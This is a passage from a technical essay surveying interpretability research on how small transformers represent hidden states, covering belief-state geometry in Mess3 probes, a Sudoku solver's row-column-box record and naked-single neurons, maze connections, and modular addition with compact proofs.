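*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) applied this theory to the Mess3 process, which has three states and three symbols. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Each state has its own symbol, which the process emits 85 per cent of the time when it is in that state.

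With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol squeezes the triangle towards one corner, and the next squeezes the result again. The possible beliefs therefore form a fractal, a pattern made of smaller, distorted copies of itself. The research group Simplex (2025) points out that this pattern follows from how an observer updates beliefs, and that neither the symbol sequences nor the three-state process contains it directly.

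Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in its residual stream to the true beliefs. The regression recovered the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. To check that the regression was not flexible enough to fit any set of beliefs, they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. The regression then placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

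However, tests on this process cannot distinguish beliefs about the hidden state from predictions of the next symbol. The correct probabilities for the next symbol form the same fractal at about two thirds of the size, so any network that predicts well produces the fractal in its output. This world model fails the "emergent" condition of Li and colleagues' definition.

Their second process addresses this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer who knows the position in this cycle predicts 50/50 before each random bit, although the beliefs at those two points are different. The process has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched the true distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched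 the distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network had kept distinctions that matter only for later symbols.

This second geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers. This is compatible with the theory, which doesn't specify a layer, but combining the layers also gave the regression several times as many inputs.

*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that training on the next token does not ensure that the last layer holds a belief state. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that the predicted belief geometries also appear in two kinds of recurrent network, so the result is not limited to transformers. The processes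 it tests include some that quantum theory can describe much more compactly than ordinary probabilities can.

### What an untrained network already contains

A probe can recover beliefs fairly well without a trained network. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states and varied how clearly the symbols revealed the state. Probes on the trained networks recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.93 in the easiest setting and 0.78 in the hardest. But probes on an untrained network did about as well, and so did probes given only the last four symbols. In the middle setting, the four-symbol probe had less than half the error of the probe on the trained network.

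The last few symbols contain most of the information about a belief, and even a network with random weights preserves those symbols, so a rough match between activations and beliefs is weak evidence of learning. This objection is weaker for the Mess3 result, where the fit improved throughout training. X also stopped training once a network was within 0.02 nats of the best possible loss (a nat is a unit of information). In the hardest setting, even exact knowledge of the hidden state would improve predictions by less than that, so a network could reach the target while ignoring all earlier symbols. The failures in that setting are therefore weak evidence of what a well-trained network would do.

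### How attention approximates the update

An ideal observer updates one belief after another, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a transformer with a single layer handles this for versions of Mess3. They propose that attention treats each earlier symbol as separate evidence and adds up the corrections:

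constrained belief = starting belief + sum of the corrections from each symbol

Each correction is the change in belief that the symbol would cause if it were the only one seen. Earlier symbols get smaller corrections because the state may have changed since they appeared. In the two-state example, a 0 raises the belief in A by 0.227, and each step multiplies this by 0.8. After two 0s the sum gives 0.5 + 0.182 + 0.145 = 0.827, while the exact belief is 0.781. After four 0s it gives 1.04, which is too large to be a probability. Adding corrections is a reasonable first approximation, but the sum needs further adjustment to match the exact belief.

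For Mess3, the shrinking factor is 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. Attention in the trained network decreased with distance at about this rate and hardly depended on which symbols occurred. The vectors the head added pointed towards the corners of a triangle, one for each symbol. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the fractal of true beliefs but closely matched the constrained equation when the symbols were moderately informative. The MLP then transformed this fractal into the true one. Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain how the MLP does this, so their account covers about half of the computation.

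They found these patterns with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which activations vary most without using the true beliefs. The beliefs therefore account for much of the variation in the activations, which the regression alone could not show.

The theory also predicts when one attention head is too few. If x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so a symbol counts for a state at one distance and against it at the next. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't reverse a symbol's effect in this way. Networks with one head did worse on these processes and represented the beliefs incompletely. With two heads, the network used vectors pointing in opposite directions, one for the positive corrections and one for the negative. Piotrowski and colleagues noticed the rate at which attention fell before they derived the full equations,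 so not all of these results were predicted in advance. The need for a second head is a stronger test because it follows from the process and the architecture alone.

### Several hidden processes at once

The number of joint states grows quickly when a sequence depends on several hidden variables. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with beliefs that vary in two dimensions. They encoded each combination of outputs as one of 432 tokens, so the data did not explicitly show that there were five parts. A joint belief over all combinations would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10, and they lose no information if the processes are independent.

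After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. The five beliefs occupied nearly perpendicular planes, and the token embeddings already separated the five parts before the first layer. A wider network with 480 dimensions also kept the beliefs separate, so lack of space doesn't explain the result.

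They then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the five beliefs depend on each other, so a network that keeps them separate predicts less accurately. Even so, every network's representation first reached about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a fifth of the tokens replaced, it stayed close to ten dimensions, and with more noise it slowly expanded. Transformers therefore seem to learn separate beliefs at first, even when a joint one would predict better. This matters for larger models because a joint belief about everything in a text would not fit into a residual stream.

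### Whether the network uses its beliefs

In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested whether the same Mess3 network uses the geometry, which the 2024 paper had not done. They changed the activations so that a probe would decode a different belief from them, then compared the network's predictions with those implied by that belief.

| Method of finding the directions | Error in reading beliefs | Error in predictions after the edit |
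|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search for directions that steer | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression, the method that had revealed the fractal, recovered the beliefs most accurately, but editing along the directions it found had almost no effect on the predictions. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights in the probe, recovered the beliefs less accurately, but editing along its directions changed the predictions largely as the theory requires. Emneby and colleagues fitted every candidate probe only to read beliefs, then chose the penalty strength that made the edits work best.

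The formula for a probe's weight along each principal direction of the activations shows how this can happen:

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty)

Without a penalty, a linear probe gives a weight of 0.25 to a direction with variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target, and a weight of 10 to a direction with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. A penalty of 0.1 barely changes the first weight but reduces the second to about 0.01. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5 per cent of the ordinary probe's squared weight, although the network's output did not depend on it.

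The two methods that steered well recovered only a distorted version of the fractal. This is probably because the output matrix produces logits, which are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, so the directions that affect its output encode the beliefs in a distorted form. Ordinary regression could correct the distortion using tiny signals that the network does not use.

The edits show that the network's predictions depend on something close to the belief plane, but not that the network uses one belief to compute the next. Emneby and colleagues intervened after the last layer, whose output isn't passed to later positions in a transformer. Since beliefs and predictions carry the same information in Mess3, the experiment mainly tests whether the output matrix uses the expected directions. A stronger test would edit an earlier layer of the network trained on the process with random bits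 and look for an effect on predictions several symbols later.

X's interventions also came after the last layer. Replacing the activation with the average activation for a chosen state moved predictions towards that state's true symbol probabilities in the easy and middle settings, but using the average for a wrong state did not.

### Beliefs in language models

A researcher can give a language model a sequence from a known process and look for the belief it should form. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions roughly matched the distribution. Its activations lay on one curve as the mean varied and on another as the spread varied. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700, the model quickly adjusted the mean of its predictions, but they stayed too spread out for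 about 300 tokens.

They also tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500. Pushing the activations in a straight line towards those for 700 gave predictions that were centred correctly but much too spread out. Following the curve kept the spread closer to the correct value. This is good evidence that the curve's shape affects the output, although they found the curve by inspecting the activations rather than predicting it beforehand.

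Two other studies test whether models use the beliefs they represent. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives Qwen3-1.7B sequences from hidden Markov processes and compares how well a probe reads the model's beliefs with how well swapping activations along the same directions between sequences changes its answer. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) inserts a different belief into models that make recommendations. The recommendation changes as the new belief implies, while a random vector hardly affects it. Only a large intervention has this effect, so the belief may be spread across many activations.

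### When nobody knows the process

An advance prediction is valuable because researchers cannot adjust it to fit the activations. With OthelloGPT, linear probes failed until Nanda and colleagues changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". For Mess3, the process determined the correct labels before training. But a regression still fits the probe to those labels afterwards, so it needs the same controls as any other probe. The most persuasive predictions in these studies involve no fitted labels, such as about 10 dimensions instead of 242 and the need for a second attention head.

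Nobody can make such predictions for human text in general, because nobody knows the process that produces it. As Shai and colleagues noted in 2024, a hidden Markov process with infinitely many states can describe any set of sequences, so the claim that text has hidden states rules out nothing until someone specifies them. Even then, calculating the ideal beliefs would soon become impractical. The structure would also have to allow for many kinds of source. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai) shows that for artificial mixtures, the part of the geometry belonging to each source grows or shrinks with the evidence for that source.

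One solution is to add a known process to otherwise ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had the language model Gemma-2-2B write documents while one of eight unrelated features slightly biased its choice of words. The features were arranged in a ring, and each stayed active for about 20 tokens on average before one of its two neighbours replaced it. Jerpelea trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on these documents and compared its activations with the exact beliefs of an observer who knew the whole procedure.

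A linear probe recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.49. It identified the active feature 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the ideal observer. However, a control network trained on text in which the feature could jump to any of the other seven reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the features rather than from learning how they follow one another.

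The arrangement of the features is better evidence. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each feature, using only text before the first change so that traces of a neighbouring feature could not create a ring by themselves. The true circular order fitted these averages best out of the 2,520 possible orders, but it did not stand out in the control networks. The ring was not the main pattern in the activations, and Jerpelea did not test whether the network uses it.

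Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief geometries in Gemma-2-9B, a real language model whose training text doesn't come from a known process. Levinson grouped features from a sparse autoencoder and kept 13 groups whose activations seemed to fill a triangle or tetrahedron. If position within the shape represents a belief, it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three random groups did.

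Only one of the five groups also steered the model's text in the expected direction. Its corners seemed to correspond to the third, first and second person, but a language model used as a judge could not reliably recognise the second-person corner even in unedited text. The group scored 0.42 for steering, and one of the random groups reached 0.36. The group with the clearest advantage in prediction had no clear meaning. Without a known process, Levinson could not calculate the correct probabilities at any point in the text, so a triangle that predicts well might represent a belief or several overlapping properties of the text.

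## A Sudoku solver traced from board to digit

Someone who searches ordinary text for belief states doesn't know which hidden states to look for. Sudoku poses a milder form of this problem. Its rules are simple and public, but one can describe a position by the digit in each cell, by the digits each cell could still take, or by the digits each row, column and box already contains. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, tested all three descriptions on a transformer trained to solve Sudoku puzzles. They then traced the most common kind of move from the network's record of the board to its output.

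### Puzzles written as sequences of moves

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, arranged in nine rows, nine columns and nine three-by-three boxes. Some cells start with digits, called clues. The solver fills in the rest so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. An empty cell's candidates are the digits that don't yet appear in its row, column or box.

A cell with only one candidate is a naked single. Suppose an empty cell's row contains 1, 4 and 7, its column contains 2, 4 and 9, and its box contains 3, 5 and 6. Only 8 is left, so the cell must be 8. A hidden single is a digit that can go in only one cell of some row, column or box, even if that cell has other candidates.

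The training data uses 729 tokens that each place one digit in one cell, plus a few marker tokens. Each sequence lists the clues, a marker that ends them, and then the moves of a conventional solving program. The program fills in all the naked singles it can find, in random order, before it looks for hidden singles. If it finds neither, it picks one of the cells with the fewest candidates and guesses. When a guess leads to a contradiction, a marker cancels that branch and the program tries another digit.

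The network has eight layers and a residual stream of 576 numbers. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained it on 2.7 million puzzles to predict everything after the clues. On 150,000 new puzzles, it got 98.4 per cent of cells right and completed 97.5 per cent of grids without an error.

The order of the moves in the training data matters a great deal. Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, trained a transformer of the same size on solutions in different orders. It solved about 1 per cent of puzzles when the training solutions filled the cells in random order, 7.2 per cent when they went from top left to bottom right, and 87.2 per cent when they followed a solver's order, from easy cells to hard ones. Most of its remaining errors came from choosing the wrong cell to fill next. When the researchers supplied the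 easiest cell, its accuracy per cell rose from 94.2 to 99.0 per cent.

In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025), Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos added guessing and backtracking to the training sequences, and Kniazev and Fijalkow followed their design. These sequences guide a network much more than OthelloGPT's random games did, because they demonstrate a method that depends on candidates. Computing those candidates would greatly help a network imitate the method well.

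### Rows, columns and boxes

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained linear probes on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on 1,280. The probes read the activations at the marker that ends the clues.

| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The digit in a cell | 81, each with nine possible answers | 80% |
| Whether a digit is a candidate in a cell | 729 | 100% for a cell's full set of candidates |
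| Whether a row, column or box contains a digit | 243 | 100% for a full set of nine digits |

An analyst who tested only the first description would have found an imprecise copy of the board, and might have concluded that the network doesn't track it properly. Labeling single squares "mine" and "yours" made linear probes work on OthelloGPT, but in Sudoku the description also had to use a unit other than the single square.

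The record of rows, columns and boxes doesn't always determine which cell holds a digit. Suppose a grid has three 5s, at row 1 column 5, row 2 column 2 and row 6 column 1. If we move them to row 1 column 1, row 2 column 5 and row 6 column 2, the 5s still occupy the same rows, columns and boxes. Both boards rule out further 5s in the same places, so a solver that also records which cells are empty doesn't need to distinguish them.

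The record allows a good guess at the digit in a filled cell, because that digit must be present in the cell's row, column and box, and usually few others are present in all three. With 25 clues scattered at random over a finished grid, a guess among the digits present in all three would be right roughly 80 per cent of the time. The cell probes were about as accurate, so they may have recovered only what the rows, columns and boxes imply.

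The candidate probes also describe single cells, and they were perfect. Someone who stopped there could have made a different mistake and concluded that the network stores a separate list of candidates for each cell. Kniazev and Fijalkow noticed that the probe directions for the same digit in different cells were related. If each one is the sum of a row direction, a column direction and a box direction, all perpendicular and equally long, then

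cosine between two cells = number of rows, columns and boxes they share / 3

Two cells in the same row but different boxes should have a cosine of 0.33, and two cells in the same row and box should have 0.67. At layer 6, the measured averages were about 0.33 and 0.65, and the cosine was close to zero for cells that shared no row, column or box. The sum also explains why a linear probe can read the candidates. A digit is a candidate only if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box, so the probe needs to check whether the sum is zero.

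A perfect probe therefore doesn't prove that the analyst has found the network's own units. Comparing the successful probes revealed the simpler description. That description also fits the network better, because 243 directions can all be perpendicular in 576 dimensions and 729 cannot.

One reservation about calling this record a world model is that a linear probe could read it directly from the clues, because row 1 contains a 5 exactly when one of the clue tokens places a 5 there. Under a strict reading of Li and colleagues' definition, the record therefore fails the "learned" condition. However, a linear probe could also read the digits in single cells from the clues, and the network did not keep those in an equally readable form. The record also took a stable form only at layer 4, so the network seems to assemble it over several layers.

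The other reservation is that the probes examined only one position in the sequence. Attention can still retrieve any clue from the position where the clue appears, so the results don't show that the network as a whole has discarded the contents of cells.

Kniazev and Fijalkow also applied the probes to later steps of the solution. The probes' exact accuracy fell towards zero as the grid filled up, but in the middle layers they still ranked digits that were present above digits that were absent almost perfectly. The directions had stayed the same, and only the cut-off between "absent" and "present" was wrong, because it had been fitted on sparse grids. They sorted the results by the number of empty cells, so the results don't isolate the hardest case, in which the network has to remove digits from its record after a failed guess.

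### From the record to a naked single

To test whether the network uses the record, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 positions and edited the activations as though the network had already made its next move. If it was about to place an 8, they set the activations along the directions for "8 is in this row", "8 is in this column" and "8 is in this box" to their values one step later. At layer 4, the edit lowered the move's logit by about 25, from an average of 16.8. The network's top prediction changed in more than 99 per cent of cases, and in 73 per cent the new prediction was a legal placement on the original board.

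The size of this effect is hard to interpret because some of the drop may come from general disruption. The same edit reduced the logit by 9 to 15 at the earliest layers, before the stable record had formed, and Kniazev and Fijalkow did not report a comparison with random directions.

The tests of attention heads have a better control. Several heads in the middle layers attend mainly to particular rows, columns or boxes, or to groups of three. A head that attends to the middle three columns lowers the logits for repeating a digit within a column and raises the logits for digits missing from the column. The researchers replaced the outputs of three such heads with their averages and measured the logits of illegal moves.

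| Where the head attends | Change in that region | Change in a comparable region |
|---|---|---|
| Middle three columns | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Bottom three rows | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Each head suppresses illegal moves in one region. The changes are small compared with a typical winning logit of about 17, which makes sense because several heads can cover the same region.

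The network has usually determined which digit belongs in a naked-single cell before the last MLP. Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the logit lens to the input to the last MLP for about 1.07 million naked singles, and the correct digit ranked first among the nine for its cell in 98.8 per cent of them. The network still has to select a cell, because every output token specifies both a cell and a digit.

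They found 91 neurons in the last MLP that help it do so. Each is tied to a single cell and is much more active when that cell has exactly one candidate. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one neuron and ten have two. When a neuron fires, it raises the logits for all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount and barely affects other cells.

Suppose that before the last MLP, placing an 8 in our example cell has a logit of 4, the other eight digits there have logits of −2, and the best move in any other cell has a logit of 6. If the neuron adds 11 to the logits of all nine digits in the example cell, the 8 rises to 15 and the other eight digits rise to 9. The 8 still has the highest logit in its cell, and it now exceeds the best move elsewhere. The neuron thus selects the cell after earlier layers have selected the digit.

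The ablation supports this account. Kniazev and Fijalkow took 1,000 positions with two naked singles, between which the network divides its probability. They identified the neuron or neurons for the cell the network was about to fill and set them to their average activation. The logit of the correct digit in that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the other naked single rose by 0.7. Because both measurements come from the same run on the same board, general damage to the network can't explain the difference.

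A separate calculation from the neurons' output weights gave a boost of only 3.0 logits, probably for an activation of 1. The researchers selected neurons whose average activation was at least 3 higher for a naked single than otherwise, which would explain most of the gap between the two figures.

### What the Sudoku account leaves out

Kniazev and Fijalkow describe their result as an end-to-end account of how a transformer solves a reasoning task, but it covers only one kind of move and leaves out a step. The network can't detect a naked single just by adding up its record, because the same digit can appear in more than one group. In the example above, the row, column and box contain nine digits in total, but 4 appears twice, so they exclude only eight. With one more repetition, the same total would leave two candidates. The network has to determine whether each digit appears in any of the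 three groups, then count the digits that don't. Kniazev and Fijalkow show when the final neurons fire and how they affect the output, but not how the network does this count. They also don't explain how the attention heads select their regions.

Hidden singles need a different mechanism, because the cell may have several candidates, in which case its neuron would stay inactive. The network would have to compare one digit's possible places across a whole row, column or box. Guessing and backtracking also remain unexplained. Kniazev and Fijalkow call naked singles the most common forced placement but don't report their share of all moves, so we don't know how many moves the account explains. The 91 neurons make up about 0.3 per cent of the network's neurons.

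Harder techniques are outside its scope. One is the naked pair. If two cells in a row both have only 1 and 9 as candidates, no other cell in that row can be 1 or 9. The program that produced the training sequences never uses this technique and guesses instead. This rarely matters, because Giannoulis and colleagues found that the simple rules and one correct guess solve about 99.8 per cent of randomly generated puzzles.

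Shah and colleagues trained their network on solutions from a program that uses naked pairs and other advanced techniques. They gave the network the position of an empty cell and compared the network's most likely digits for that cell with the program's candidates. On puzzles the network went on to solve, the overlap was 93 per cent with 35 cells filled and 99 per cent with 75. This suggests that the network takes account of the candidates, but simple exclusion by row, column and box might produce much of the same overlap, and the study did not trace a mechanism.

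The findings about the naked-single neurons come from one trained network, and another training run might divide the work differently. *One Model, Two Roles* (2026) checked for this kind of variation in a recurrent transformer by repeating its attention interventions on five separately trained copies, with the same 1,000 mazes each time. The model got 93.8 per cent of cells right when one part of it could attend only to each cell's true neighbours, compared with 84.6 per cent when that part could attend only to the same number of randomly chosen cells.

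### Connections in a maze

Maze-solving transformers are similarly hard to describe. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sequences that list a maze's connections in random order, then the start, the target and the shortest path. Linear probes applied to the best networks at the token just before the path recovered the maze's walls with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Other networks solved mazes well, but the probes could not recover the layout from them. Either these networks solved mazes without a map, or they stored one in a form the probes could not detect. The study did not test whether any of the networks used such a map.

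In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) searched for the connections with sparse autoencoders instead. They studied two networks, Terry and Stan, which solved 94.3 and 96.6 per cent of mazes. Terry has one feature for each connection. Stan represents each connection with a feature specific to it and a general feature that all connections share. A probe for a connection in Stan would mix the two, so an edit along the probe's direction would also change the shared feature. Spies and colleagues think this is why earlier attempts to edit such networks with probes failed. Their method still used labelled connections to pick out the relevant features, so it reduced but did not remove the influence of the analyst's description.

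They then changed the features and checked whether the network's path followed the altered maze. They added a connection by setting its feature to a high value at every separator in the list of connections, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. Adding worked better than removing. In Stan, adding succeeded in 35 per cent of cases and removing never did.

However, Stan's failures at removal are weak evidence about its features. To test removal, the researchers had to start with a maze that had an extra connection, which made the input longer than any in training. Stan could not solve such mazes even without an edit, though it could use an extra connection when the researchers added it directly to the activations.

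Terry can handle longer inputs, so its results are a fairer comparison. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. But the edits also differed in size. Adding a connection wrote it at every separator, while removing one changed little except at the one separator where its feature was active. The original tokens also still listed the removed connection, so later layers may have been able to recover it.

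## Modular addition and explanations that can be proved

The Sudoku account covers only one kind of move. Researchers have come closer to a complete account for a simpler task, addition modulo p. Adding two numbers modulo p means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Clock arithmetic is the case p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The task has so few possible inputs that a computer can try them all in moments, which raises the question of what an explanation adds to an exhaustive test.

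### Adding by going round a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Each input has the form "a b =", and the network predicts the answer after the equals sign. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed improvement is called grokking. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation.

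The trained network places the numbers on circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and the network represents it by the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a full turn takes care of the remainder. The network obtains the coordinates of the sum by multiplying those of the inputs:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

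sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output matrix compares this point with the point for every possible answer c, which gives the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

If p = 7 and the inputs are 3 and 6, their ordinary sum is 9, so the correct answer is 2. The score for answer c is cos(2πk(9 − c)/7).

| Answer c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
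| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer leads by 0.38. Adding k = 2 widens the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. With p = 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.0015, so the network needs several, and it uses five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

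Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies sharply raised the network's loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. Deleting everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the part of the output that the account leaves out was slightly harmful noise. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas, each built from sines and cosines of a single frequency. This raised the loss by 3 per cent and did not change the accuracy.

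The account also explains the sudden improvement on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network's performance on its training examples depended on the five frequencies at earlier stages of training. This dependence began to grow after about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. That improvement came after about 9,400 passes, when weight decay, which favours smaller weights during training, removed the memorised answers that had been interfering. Nanda and colleagues could track this progress but could not predict when the jump in accuracy would come.

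Of the networks discussed so far, this one is the strongest candidate for what Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding, because it replaced thousands of memorised sums with one compact method.

### The clock and the pizza

Other networks with perfect scores on the same task use a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method above the clock and compared it with what happens when a network cannot use attention to multiply. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and, in some of them, fixed the attention so that it always weighted both inputs equally. These networks take the average of the two points on the circle, which lies somewhere inside it, and work out which "pizza slice" contains it. The direction of that midpoint determines the sum, and the network can recover it with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.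 The score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. In the example with p = 7, the points for 3 and 6 are 154 degrees apart at k = 1, so their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre and every score shrinks to 22 per cent of its clock value. At k = 2, the distance is 0.90, so that frequency has to contribute most to the scores. A clock network does not have this weakness because its scores do not depend on how far apart the inputs are.

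To find out which method a network used, Zhong and colleagues deleted all but one circle of its embeddings. In a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula then explained 99 per cent of the variation in the logits, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The network got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and failed on pairs of numbers certain distances apart, as the pizza formula implies. It got 91 per cent right with three circles, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer on another.

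Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention set between fixed and normal, and found that the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention became stronger. Many networks used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The other networks used lines or more complicated curves that Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail. The cut-off for a clean circle was strict, but even on this task the methods that researchers understand best were in the minority.

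The difference between the clock and the pizza depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders after several divisions. If so, the networks combine frequencies in similar ways but compute each one differently. Choosing between explanations that fit the same evidence is harder in larger models.

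### Turning an account into a proof

An ablation tests an explanation of a network on the inputs researchers run, and it gives an average result. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies a stricter test by using the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all possible inputs.

The networks were trained to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters, and the 151 networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. If the input is 5, 20, 10, 21, the 21 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and the 20 gets nearly all the rest, so 21 gets the highest logit.

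A proof of this kind consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number cannot exceed the true accuracy. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. They judge a proof by its length and by how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true one. Either goal is easy to meet by itself. Proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no computation, and running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation.

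Knowing the mechanism allows the program to skip cases. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this type is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more varied sequences that mix them. The program therefore has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four. The shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. The program assigns the worst possible values to whatever the account leaves unexplained.

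| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The last proof takes 16 times less computation than the middle one, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. Some proofs about as long as the last one treated the unexplained parts more crudely and guaranteed almost nothing.

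The amount of computation a proof requires can therefore serve as a measure of understanding. Someone who knows nothing about the mechanism has to try every case, and each correct insight reduces the number of cases to check. The guaranteed accuracy also depends on how well the explanation matches the network. Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same length across their networks and obtained better guarantees for those whose attention followed the size rule most closely, though the relationship was moderate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can evaluate any causal explanation of a network, whatever technique produced it.

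### Why small errors block short proofs

Suppose an account leaves out 100 small terms, each either +0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are unrelated, the terms mostly cancel and their total is usually around 1 in magnitude. If all the signs agree, the magnitude is 10. A proof has to allow for 10 unless it shows that the terms cancel, and checking the signs one by one is the kind of long calculation the proof was supposed to avoid.

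Gross and colleagues encountered this problem in a single-layer network. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and one component of the product is about 620 times as large as the next, so approximating the product by that component works well. But when they approximated each of the four matrices separately, to avoid multiplying them, they had to assume that the four errors combined in the worst way. Their limit on the error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

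Such errors could compound more in a network with more layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why errors in a network cancel. If so, a correct and useful account of a large network might still never yield a short proof.

### Inside the MLP of the addition network

The account of modular addition also had a gap, because Nanda and colleagues had described the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how its neurons turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had checked this step in a pizza network by running every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how the neurons do this in pizza networks trained on addition modulo 59.

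They found that each neuron has a main frequency and an angle φ of its own. Its input is a wave in a + b shifted by φ, and its effect on the logits is a wave in c shifted by 2φ. The angles of the neurons are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral over all angles:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

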